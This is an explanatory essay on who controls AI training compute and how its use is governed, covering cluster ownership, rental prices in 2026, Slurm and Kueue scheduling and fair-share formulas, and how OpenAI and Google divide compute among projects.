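# Who Controls Access to AI Training Compute and How Its Use Is Governed

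## What there is to control and who is in a position to control it

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. The industry calls the capacity of those chips "compute". Because compute is scarce and a developer cannot build a large model without it, company policies, commercial contracts and national laws now govern who can use it. These rules range from the share of machines that one research team gets in a given week to the licence that a chipmaker needs before it ships a server abroad.

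### Clusters and training runs

The chips are accelerators, which carry out the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU. Nvidia's GPUs are usually installed eight to a server. A cluster consists of many servers, a fast network that lets them work on a single job, data storage, and power and cooling.

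A training run is one continuous job that produces or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. At each step, the accelerators pass a batch of training data through the model, measure the error in its output, compute how much each parameter contributed to that error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this for many thousands of batches.

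No single chip can train a large model. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training needs further memory for its working values. Engineers therefore split the model and the data across many chips, which must exchange results at every step, so one slow link or dead server can hold up all the others. This makes chips in distant buildings less useful for training than the same chips side by side. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, had this problem at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that network delays and mismatched chips caused trouble when SpaceX tried to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

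Requests for computing time are usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one accelerator in use or reserved for one hour, so a developer that wants 1,024 H100s for 90 days needs 1,024 × 90 × 24 = 2,211,840 GPU-hours, which would take a single chip 252 years. The size of the training run itself is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 10^15 FLOP per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the developer's software sustains 40% of that rate, a fair assumption for a well-tuned job, the run adds up to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A chip that is reserved but idle uses up GPU-hours without performing any FLOP.

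### Who holds power over a cluster

Five parties can hold such power. The owner has title to the chips. The operator runs the machines day to day and holds the administrative credentials. The developer trains the model. The individual user is the engineer or researcher who submits a particular job. The government makes the law that binds the other four. Meta is owner, operator and developer in the data centres it owns and runs. Elsewhere, different bodies often hold these roles, and the deal between SpaceX and Anthropic separates nearly all of them.

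SpaceX described that deal in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the United States. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for access to capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, and either company may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX is the operator and Anthropic the developer, but SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, since it trains its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. A SpaceWar commentary on the filing points to a separate "compute lease" under which SpaceX pays about $20.2 billion to Valor, an investment firm run by SpaceX board member Antonio Gracias. If that lease covers the chips themselves, as its name suggests, Valor owns part of SpaceX's hardware but neither runs the machines nor trains models on them. The individual users are the Anthropic employees who submit jobs.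 The US government's export rules limit which foreign customers SpaceX could have served instead.

The sums have grown since. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the contracted capacity, and Google had agreed to pay $920 million a month from October, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). Payments this large give the developer leverage too. SpaceX can in principle take its machines back after a notice period as long as the example run, but it would lose one of its largest sources of income.

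The individual user usually has the least bargaining power. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that less than two years later Google cut his team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI.

### What a policy has to settle, and where it takes hold

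Every policy on the use of a cluster, whether a company or a state writes it, answers three questions: who may use the machines, how much they may use, and which software may run. For the example cluster the answers might be a list of twenty engineers, a ceiling of 1,024 chips for 90 days, and a rule that only code the security team has approved may start. An answer on paper stops nobody, though. Someone has to enforce it, and there are seven layers at which they can:

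- **Building and power.** Whoever holds the site can lock the door, unplug a rack or disconnect it from the network.
- **Firmware.** This is the low-level software stored on the chip or server board; it runs before anything else and can block code that lacks an approved signature.
- **Operating system.** Its administrator determines which accounts can log in to a machine and which programs can reach the accelerators.
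- **Control plane.** Through this management software the operator assigns, starts, limits and shuts off machines, up to a customer's whole cluster.
- **Scheduler.** This program matches waiting jobs to free machines and holds each user or team to its quota, a fixed ceiling on consumption.
- **Contract.** It gives each side claims against the other, such as a right to suspend service after a breach, and in the end a court has to back them.
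- **Law.** A government can forbid a sale, require a licence or punish a use after the fact.

The layers of control differ in how precisely they can be applied and how easily a user can evade them. Cutting power to a rack is hard to evade, but it stops every job on the rack, including those nobody objects to. A scheduler can stop a single job, but an engineer with full control of the operating system may be able to start jobs without going through the scheduler. Law applies to every company in a jurisdiction, but on its own it doesn't let officials see what a particular machine is doing.

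No one party holds all seven. AI laboratories that sign contracts of four or five years very often rent bare metal, physical machines on which the customer controls the operating system, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports. The cloud provider then keeps the building and the control plane, while the developer controls most of what lies between. Possession still matters a great deal, because whoever has the chip configures its network connection and so can keep everyone else off it, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes. The paper also discusses exploratory ideas for enforcement inside the hardware, such as physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, or a lock that several parties must open before a risky run can start.

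### Why compute and not data or algorithms

A government that wanted to influence which AI models get built could try to control compute, training data, algorithms or the finished models. Sastry and colleagues argue that controlling compute would be more effective than controlling the others. They rate each option on four properties, based on their own judgement rather than measurement.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
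|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

Excludability is the strongest part of the case. While one job is using a chip's capacity, no other job can use it, and the holder can cut a user off at any time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and nobody can recall it; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also easy to count. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their rated speed and the hours available can calculate the largest training run a cluster could have performed. The figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP above comes from this calculation, with an allowance for imperfect use.

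A cluster of the size in the example is less detectable than the machines Sastry and colleagues have in mind, such as a 20,000-chip H100 cluster, which draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. At their figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 1,024 chips draw about 1.3 megawatts. The big cloud companies' data centres mostly exceed 100 megawatts, so the example run would account for only a small share of one's power use, and satellite images would not reveal it. Even a regulator who knew the building would not know what was running there, but the operator could. Most schemes for overseeing compute therefore depend on the operator more than on the owner or the state.

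The supply of advanced AI chips is concentrated in a few companies. When the paper appeared in 2024, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. A supplier with that much of the market can set terms for machines it has already sold. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to give at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The instruction was reportedly verbal and limited to new deals, and Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. If the report is right, Nvidia is setting limits on who may use the machines, even though it is outside the five roles.

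The main reservation about controlling compute is that AI development keeps getting more efficient. Better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations, and better chips perform more operations per dollar. Sastry and colleagues put the doubling time of GPU price-performance at two to two and a half years. At the slower rate, a run of a given size costs a quarter as much after five years, even if algorithms don't improve. A compute rule that covers every developer of a certain capability today will therefore miss some later. The researchers also concede that, even without these gains, some narrow models could be dangerous despite using little compute. I think their argument still holds as a claim about timing. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, much faster than chips got cheaper, and new general capabilities have tended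 to appear first in the largest runs. Controls on compute can reach those runs while few organisations can afford them. This gains time, but the controls have to be applied before training ends, because the finished model is a file that someone can steal or publish.

### What the example costs in late 2026

Whatever the long-run trend, rental prices rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps buyers find clusters, put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Hindustan Times reports that the firm's figures showed a 60% rise in the year to October 2026, which would bring the $1.70 price to roughly $2.70.

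Shorter rentals have no single price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. The first measure gives more weight to large rentals and the second rests on 36 list prices, so neither is definitive. At those rates, 2,211,840 GPU-hours would cost $6.1 million and $7.8 million respectively. A reading of $2.95 on 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), would bring the cost to $6.5 million.

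A buyer might not find a seller at those prices. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s (a later version with more memory) in early 2026, half the providers it asked had nothing left. The example needs sixteen times as many GPUs. In 2025 a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator could not find a suitable contract for 120 GPUs over two months.

A 90-day rental is itself hard to get. Most large neoclouds prefer to rent for at least a year, and by mid-2026 SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* (2026) identified only a few that still offered 90-day terms, sometimes with the whole contract payable in advance. A developer that had to rent 1,024 chips for a full year at $2.70 would owe about $24 million, for four times the GPU-hours it wanted. Short contracts also cost more. IREN, a data-centre company, told investors in November that it had signed a five-year contract at $22 million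 of annual revenue per megawatt and a shorter one at over $40 million, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. The ratio is more useful here than the level because these are not H100 prices.

The GPU shortage showed signs of easing by the end of November, mostly in newer chips. SpaceX cut its asking price for small, short rentals of Nvidia's B200 and B300 from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note described in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers were offering spare capacity to American buyers after Washington tightened its rules. But the H100's price rose 2.1% in the last week of the month.

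## Giving people and programs access and dividing the machine time

A developer that has rented its 1,024 H100s still has to divide them among users. Its engineers, and the programs that submit jobs for them, will usually request more GPUs than the cluster has. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has thousands of GPUs for about 150 researchers. Yet at any moment, requests total two to three times the GPUs available, according to Ai2's October 2026 post *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*.

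### From first login to last

An administrator first creates an identity for each person, usually by linking the cluster to the company's login system, so that every job has a name attached to it. Programs that submit jobs automatically, such as a pipeline that tests each new version of a model overnight, need identities too. If the pipeline uses an engineer's password, its jobs are recorded as hers, and it breaks when she leaves. It is safer to give the pipeline its own service account, with a named person responsible for it and a credential that expires after hours or days.

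The administrator then assigns a role, which is a set of permissions. A researcher can submit jobs and cancel her own, a team leader can cancel anyone's in the team, and only administrators can change the limits, so a researcher who is short of GPUs can't raise her own limit. In Slurm, an open-source scheduler common at universities and supercomputing centres, an administrator lists which accounts each user may charge. If a user submits a job under an account that isn't listed for her, Slurm rejects it as having an invalid account, as a flowchart from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows. The site has to switch this enforcement on, and *Slurm job scheduler*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), does so in its sample settings.

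Some teams want permissions that are unsafe to grant on a shared cluster, such as the right to install their own extensions. Nvidia's *How to Run Isolated Tenant Kubernetes Clusters on Shared GPU Infrastructure* describes a setup in which each team has its own control plane, where its members can be full administrators, while a shared scheduler enforces every team's GPU quota. The tutorial recommends this setup for teams that trust each other and separate machines for teams that don't.

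Quotas prevent one user from taking the whole cluster and stop forgotten jobs from running for months. At the University of Washington, an ordinary job can use up to 16 GPUs for 24 hours, an interactive session can use two for eight hours, and a debugging job can use one for one hour. Slurm, the scheduler, rejects a job that requests too much time, but a job that would take its group over a GPU limit waits.

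Jobs that pass these checks join a queue, so engineers do not have to compete for each machine as it comes free. Many operators also allow preemption, in which the scheduler interrupts a running job to free its machines for more urgent work. University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* allows only interactive jobs to preempt general jobs that have run for at least five minutes, and no job can preempt a protected one.

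The scheduler records who ran each job, on how many accelerators and for how long. Teams need these records to settle disputes over whether each got its share, and auditors can use them as evidence. When someone leaves or a project ends, the administrator disables the identity, revokes its keys and cancels any jobs still running under it.

### How Slurm ranks the queue

Slurm gives each waiting job a priority number. It scores the job between 0 and 1 on several factors, multiplies each score by a weight the site chooses, and adds the results (*Priority and Fair Trees*, 2019, by SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm). The factors include waiting time, job size, service class, the group of machines requested, and a fair-share score that falls as a team uses more than its allotted share. DTU gives fair share a weight of 1,000,000 and each of the other factors 100,000.

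According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, Slurm first takes jobs that can preempt others, then jobs with an advance reservation, then jobs in a higher tier of machines. It compares priority numbers only after that, so the job with the highest number does not always go first.

SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the formula for the fair-share score:

F = 2^(-U/S)

U is a team's share of recent use and S is the share it is entitled to. Suppose two teams are each entitled to half the example cluster, so S is 0.5 for both, and one has used 75% of the recent GPU-hours and the other 25%. The heavier user scores 2^(-0.75/0.5) = 2^(-1.5), or about 0.35. The lighter user scores 2^(-0.25/0.5) = 2^(-0.5), or about 0.71. A team would score 0.5 if it had used exactly its half and 1 if it had used nothing. With DTU's weights, the gap between the two teams comes to about 354,000 points.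 A job can gain at most 100,000 points by waiting, so waiting alone cannot move the heavier user's job ahead of the lighter user's.

Slurm counts recent use more heavily, discounting past use by a half-life that the site sets. DTU's half-life is seven days, so a GPU-hour from a week ago counts half as much as one from today, and one from two weeks ago counts a quarter as much. If the 75:25 split had lasted for months and the team that had used less then had the whole cluster to itself, the two teams' discounted use would be equal after about four days.

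The full version of the formula also counts colleagues' use against a user. In SchedMD's worked example, a user who has never run a job shares an account with someone who has consumed 25% of the machine, although the account is entitled to only 10%. The user who has run nothing scores 0.125, while a user in another account who has consumed exactly her own share scores 0.5.

Since version 19.05, released in 2019, Slurm has used a method called Fair Tree by default, though administrators can still choose this formula. Fair Tree compares accounts level by level. If one team has used a smaller fraction of its entitlement than a neighbouring team, all its users rank ahead of all the neighbouring team's users. In the two-team case, both methods produce the same order.

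### Quotas, borrowing and preemption in Kueue

Many AI companies run their clusters on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail. Its standard scheduler places the pieces of a job, called pods, one at a time, which works poorly for training. *The scheduler that starts 7 of your 8 GPU pods* (Gusev, 2026) describes a job that needs eight GPU pods but gets only seven, which start and then hang, waiting for the eighth. If this happened on the example cluster with 127 of its 128 servers running, the idle GPUs would cost about $2,800 an hour at October's price of $2.74 per GPU-hour.

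Kueue, an add-on from the Kubernetes project, holds a job back until there is enough quota for the whole job. The Kubernetes scheduler then assigns the job to machines. An administrator sets up queues, each with a quota, and can group them into a cohort so that they can borrow each other's unused quota. In an example from Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, team A has a quota of 9 processors and team B has a quota of 12. While team B is idle, team A can use all 21, but if the administrator limits team A to borrowing one processor, it can use only 10.

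Lending GPUs is safe only if the owner can get them back, and by default the owner has to wait for the borrower's jobs to finish in Kueue. If an administrator turns reclaiming on, Kueue can evict jobs instead. It considers jobs in queues that are borrowing first, then those with the lowest priority, then those that started most recently. Kueue's *Preemption* explains that Kueue makes a list of jobs to evict, then goes back through it and spares any whose machines it doesn't need.

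An optional fair-sharing mode divides the spare capacity by weight and evicts jobs from the queue that has borrowed most. One of its two eviction rules tends to evict smaller jobs, which favours large training runs. Kueue's *Fair Sharing* proves that two jobs in different queues cannot keep evicting each other, but the proof does not cover queues arranged in a hierarchy.

In *No Idle GPUs*, Kafonek and Dorsey (2026) describe how Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, divides its GPUs among teams. Important teams have reserved queues that can lend GPUs but not borrow them. Everyone else submits to a default queue, which has little quota of its own and relies on borrowed GPUs. In their example, three teams own 80, 40 and 32 GPUs and use 64, 24 and none, so the default queue can borrow 64 until the owners want them back. Kafonek and Dorsey credit the system with raising GPU utilisation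 by more than 20 percentage points but don't give the starting level.

At Runway, a reserved job may not start until 20 to 30 minutes after preemption begins, because the interrupted programs have to shut down in order. Kafonek and Dorsey also warn that Kueue tracks quotas but doesn't check the machines themselves. If the quotas add up to more than the working hardware, Kueue admits a job that Kubernetes cannot place. Runway therefore automatically blocks any settings change that would set quotas for more GPUs than exist.

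### Ai2's new scheduler

Ai2 used to divide GPU time by priority. Each team could protect its jobs from preemption on a limited number of GPUs and run unprotected jobs on any idle ones. Teams could claim HIGH priority without giving anything up, and eventually only HIGH-priority jobs ran. Debugging jobs took so long to start that researchers kept GPUs occupied with jobs that did nothing, then connected to those jobs when they needed a machine. On-call engineers spent most of their ticket time negotiating with the owners of protected jobs running on faulty machines.

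Ai2 first tightened control over priorities, then gave important projects whole blocks of GPUs. But research teams are ready to train at different times, so some blocks sat idle while other teams queued.

The new system divides time instead of machines. Managers allocate percentages of it to programs, and then to projects within them. In Ai2's illustration, a program gets 70% of capacity and one of its projects gets half of that, so the project can count on 35% of the cluster's time however many others are waiting. Managers set these percentages before the jobs exist, based on what they think each project is likely to achieve. Every protected GPU-hour comes out of a team's budget, so a team that parks an idle job on protected time now uses up its own budget. A job without budget can still run, but it has no protection.

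The last part of the design, which Ai2 calls a time-slicing contract, protects a job for a minimum run time, after which the scheduler can remove it. PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, reports on a 30-day trial. Teams received 98% of the GPU-hours due to them, and the lowest share among the 15 allocations was 90%. The 90th-percentile wait for a debugging job fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Manual repairs fell by 74%, because jobs now leave a faulty machine once their minimum time is up.

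Occupancy, the fraction of available GPU time assigned to some job, was 98% both before and after, so Ai2 changed who received GPU-hours without getting more of them from its machines. The figures are Ai2's own and cover a single month, with no second cluster for comparison. A change in the mix of jobs may explain part of the improvement, but it is unlikely to account for a 240-fold drop in waiting time. Users of interactive sessions are worse off because their sessions are now protected for eight hours at most, and large jobs still wait a long time because the free GPUs are scattered across the cluster.

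### What each method does to a large training run

A large training run cannot start until all its machines are free, and keeping some idle while waiting for the rest is expensive. If jobs are limited to 24 hours and end at an even rate, a scheduler that holds each freed GPU idle until it has 1,024 wastes about 12,300 GPU-hours, or $34,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. With a seven-day limit, it wastes seven times as much.

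Kueue has two settings for ordering jobs. Under strict ordering, a large job at the head of the queue blocks every job behind it, including those that would fit. Under the default, smaller jobs can go ahead of it, so on a busy cluster the large job may never run. Slurm uses a compromise called backfill. In an example from University of Kentucky's *Scheduling Policies*, a job that needs 32 nodes (servers) has to wait a week for them, and Slurm meanwhile runs a four-node job that will finish before then. National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Job Priorities on Kestrel* explains that a lower-priority job may go early only if it does not delay the expected start of a higher-priority one. Users therefore have to declare how long their jobs will take.

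Hard quotas are the easiest rule to check, and the only one of the four methods that can guarantee a team 1,024 GPUs on a given date. They also waste the most capacity. Kafonek and Dorsey estimate that a team using 50 of its 80 reserved nodes can leave tens of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware idle each day. A quota below 1,024 GPUs blocks the example run even when the rest of the cluster is empty, and limits on time can have a similar effect. On Berzelius, the AI cluster of Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre, a project can commit at most one month's allocation of GPU-hours to its jobs at any one time, according to the centre's *Scheduling policy and limits*. The example run uses 737,280 GPU-hours in 30 days. A project with exactly that monthly allocation could not submit the run as one 90-day job and would have to split it into three jobs, each resuming where the last stopped.

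Fair share keeps machines busy without negotiation and automatically moves teams that have waited up the queue. Harrison's *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption* reports that Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions in New York State, moved all its queues to fair share in September 2025 and dropped its priority weeks. The consortium had already halved the number of machines set aside for priority users, partly because most jobs needed only one node.

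Large jobs do worse under fair share. Nvidia's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* (2026) describes two teams with equal rights, one of which runs job after job while the other's large job waits indefinitely. A scheduler that compares only the teams' current use keeps starting the next small job because it fits and the large one doesn't. To fix this, Nvidia also counts past use, as Slurm does, so that the waiting team's claim on spare GPUs grows.

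Once a large run has started, it can keep other teams waiting. If one of the two equal teams held all 1,024 GPUs for 90 days, its score would fall to about 0.25 and the other team's would rise to nearly 1. But the scheduler uses scores only to rank waiting jobs, so without preemption the other team would get nothing until the run ended. ADMIN Magazine's *Mixed Workload Scheduling* adds that a few such runs leave fewer gaps for backfill.

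Priorities let an urgent run go ahead of a routine test. Ai2's experience suggests they stop identifying urgent work once anyone can claim the top level without giving something up. In OSMO, Nvidia's software for managing AI workflows, jobs at the high and normal levels are protected from preemption but may not borrow GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Scheduling*. If a large run has high priority but can't preempt other jobs, it only moves to the front of the queue. If it can preempt them, it can start within the hour by displacing jobs that are already running.

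Internal prices draw on what users know about the value of their jobs. Ai2 points out that users often know this better than the organisation does, but may have reasons to hide it. Charging them discourages exaggeration. The University of Washington sets a separate price for its "urgent" class, which covers jobs of up to 64 GPUs and three days, and Ai2's budgets work as a price in GPU-hours. The drawback is that the best-funded team wins, whatever its work is worth. A budget also does little to limit how many machines a team can use at once. If Ai2's project with a 35% share ran on a whole 1,024-GPU cluster, it would use up a 90-day budget in under 32 days.

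For a run like the example, Runway's arrangement looks best. A quota is reserved for the length of the run, and other jobs can borrow it until the run starts, subject to a right to reclaim it. Fair share or a budget can then set the order of everything else. The drawback is that borrowers' jobs must be able to survive interruption.

### How the division goes wrong

Idle reservations are easy to miss because a parked job counts as occupying its GPU. Ai2's occupancy was 98% while researchers were still parking jobs. A better sign is a job that holds GPUs for days and performs almost no calculations on them, but jobs that are not parked can also leave hardware idle. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, alternates between generating attempts and updating the model, and hardware assigned to one phase often waits for the other. *Google Cloud time-slices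 accelerators for RL training* (Tarre, 2026) reports tests in which accelerators were busy only about 40% of the time, and letting two jobs take turns on the same hardware raised this to about 70%. Users can also inflate their utilisation. Ai2 retells a story from a 2011 paper about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to jobs with high utilisation, so users put infinite loops in their code.

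A team that is getting too little machine time has long waits and receives fewer GPU-hours than it was due. An operator should check why the jobs are waiting before blaming a rival team. On Berzelius, the code AssocGrpGRESRunMinutes marks a job stopped by its own project's limit, and moving that job up the queue would not help. Heavy use by one person is also not always unfair. Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* discusses a user who dominated the GPUs at a Finnish university. That user could have filled them only if nobody else was waiting when the jobs started. Other users were affected later, while those jobs were still running. Aalto's 14-day half-life on past use lowers such a user's priority for the next jobs but does not take any GPUs away.

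Capacity is fragmented when enough GPUs are free in total but they are in the wrong places. In the records, an operator then sees a large job waiting even though more GPUs are free than it requested, or, under Kueue, a job marked "admitted" whose pods stay "Pending". The second pattern can also mean that the quotas exceed the working hardware, so the operator has to check both patterns against the list of healthy machines. Placement rules can reduce fragmentation. In a simulation of a 5,000-node cluster built from its 72-GPU racks, Nvidia confined small jobs to the last two nodes of each rack, which left the other nodes free for large jobs. Occupancy came within about 1% of the theoretical maximum.

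A preempted job loses whatever it has computed since it last saved its state. If the example run saved every hour, each interruption would wipe out half an hour's work on average, or 512 GPU-hours, before counting the restart. Kueue marks an interrupted job as "Evicted" and "Preempted" and records which job displaced it, so an operator can add up the losses and see which jobs caused them. An operator can also look for jobs with many evictions and a growing total of GPU-hours but no recent saved state. Chicago's guarantee of five minutes would not protect a job that saves hourly, which would need to save more often.

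Credentials that are no longer needed leave the least evidence, because a job from a forgotten account looks like any other. To find them, an administrator has to compare the scheduler's accounts with the current staff list and ask who is responsible for each service account. Disabling a login may not be enough, because a job that is already running usually doesn't need it. Similarly, cutting a queue's quota at Runway does not stop the jobs it has already started. A parked job of the kind Ai2 found is a particular risk, because someone who has left may still be able to connect to it. Short-lived credentials reduce the risk, because a pipeline stops submitting jobs if nobody renews its credentials.

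## Deciding which projects get scarce compute

A scheduler enforces shares that someone else has chosen, so the contest that matters most to researchers happens before anyone submits a job.

Organisations allocate scarce compute in three main ways. In large AI companies, executives usually rank the projects and assign compute accordingly. In an internal market, each researcher gets a budget of credits to spend on machine time, at a price that changes with demand. Programmes that run publicly owned machines mostly take written applications and ask experts to review them.

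| | Executives | Internal market | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Research chiefs and senior management | Each researcher, within a budget of credits | Expert reviewers and the programme's managers |
| Criterion | Fit with the company's strategy | What researchers will give up for the machines | Merit, feasibility and expected benefit |
| How often | Every one to three months, with exceptions in between | Continuously | At cut-off dates, or on arrival for small requests |
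| After a refusal | Ask a more senior executive | Pool credits or wait for the price to fall | Revise the application and try again |

Mixtures are common, such as Ai2's budgets, which managers set and projects spend.

### How OpenAI divides its compute

In a podcast interview in autumn 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described how the company allocated its compute. Chief executive Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, split it between research and products. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and research chief Mark Chen then divided research's share among projects. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a later report in The Verge that Simo is out and that Brockman runs day-to-day operations, with Altman still chief executive. Brockman therefore probably has more say in the split between research and products than he did at the time of the interview.

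In another podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen explained his own part in deciding which projects get compute. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. Chen wants the research organisation's roughly 500 people to learn the priorities both from what he tells them and from where the GPUs go. He says the hardest decisions are about projects that OpenAI can't fund for now. He also admits that people get creative about backroom deals for GPUs.

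Chen and Pachocki would redo the ranking at least once and perhaps three times during the 90-day example run, so whoever approves the run has to commit its 1,024 GPUs beyond the next review. Otherwise the project could drop in the ranking midway through training.

The share of compute that goes to research as a whole is harder to establish. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users), which puts research at about 74% of the total. The estimate is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. It also presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then, and research's share may well be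 smaller now.

Most of the $5 billion did not go into the final training of models that OpenAI released. Even at Epoch's high estimates for GPT-4.5, which are 100,000 H100s for 165 days at $3 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion. This fits Chen's statement that exploration uses more compute than training the finished model. Epoch's low estimates, 40,000 H100s for 90 days, still come to 39 times the GPU-hours of the example run, so at OpenAI the example run would count as a large experiment rather than a flagship training run.

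OpenAI's staff and management disagree about who benefits from the research budget. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times story, cites ten current and former employees who described a shift of resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". According to several unnamed people close to the company, researchers who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their idea. Chen rejected this, telling the paper that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and included hundreds of bottom-up projects.

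Both accounts can be true, because experiments that prepare the next GPT model count as research, as do those that test an alternative to it. A company can spend most of its compute on research and still refuse it to nearly everyone outside its main line of work. Chen's statement would address the employees' account only if OpenAI published how much of the total went to projects unrelated to GPT.

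By April 2026 OpenAI had dropped video generation. When Kantrowitz asked why in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the Sora video models are built very differently from the GPT series, and that it is hard to sustain two separate lines when compute is limited. OpenAI kept image generation because it runs on the GPT architecture, so improvements to the main models carry over to it. The company also continued some Sora research for use in robotics. Besides popularity, then, a project's chances depended on whether it shared technology with the main models.

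Even projects in the main line were short of compute. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI would not have enough for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its users. The pain of allocating compute, he said, "goes up, not down". Product demand is part of the cause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a company video in which Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch features and invest in research. These are company statements, and they also serve as an argument for OpenAI's enormous spending on data centres. But they agree with what its critics say about the shortage. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he also admitted that allocation causes the company's most intense internal conversations, which is not obviously flattering.

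The best-documented refusal concerns Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning and left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising. Tworek said publicly only that he wanted to do research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

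Pachocki may have been right about the science, but the case shows a weakness of executive allocation, because he both ranks the projects and opposed Tworek's appeal. If the chief scientist is wrong about a research direction, Altman and Brockman are the only people who can allocate GPUs and are in a good position to correct him, and they would have to overrule their own expert.

Competition for GPUs is likely to get worse as AI agents take over more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, write code faster and run more experiments. If each researcher can prepare more experiments, requests for compute grow even without more researchers. The paper also says that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

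### How Google divides its TPUs

Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, but still has to ration them. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, competes for them with Search and with Google Cloud's customers, including rival AI developers Anthropic and Meta. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times from May 2026, reports that Google Cloud's backlog, or contracted work not yet counted as revenue, had nearly doubled in a quarter to more than $460 billion. Google has to reserve capacity for those customers or build more.

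Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said that the company's leaders focus on making sure DeepMind has what it needs to build the most advanced models, because everything else at Google depends on them. Google told Bloomberg that a "rigorous, ongoing process" balances the needs of today's customers and users against long-term research. Neither statement gives a percentage, so outsiders cannot check the balance. Protecting DeepMind's total compute also does little to help a DeepMind researcher whose project is unrelated to Gemini, Google's main model.

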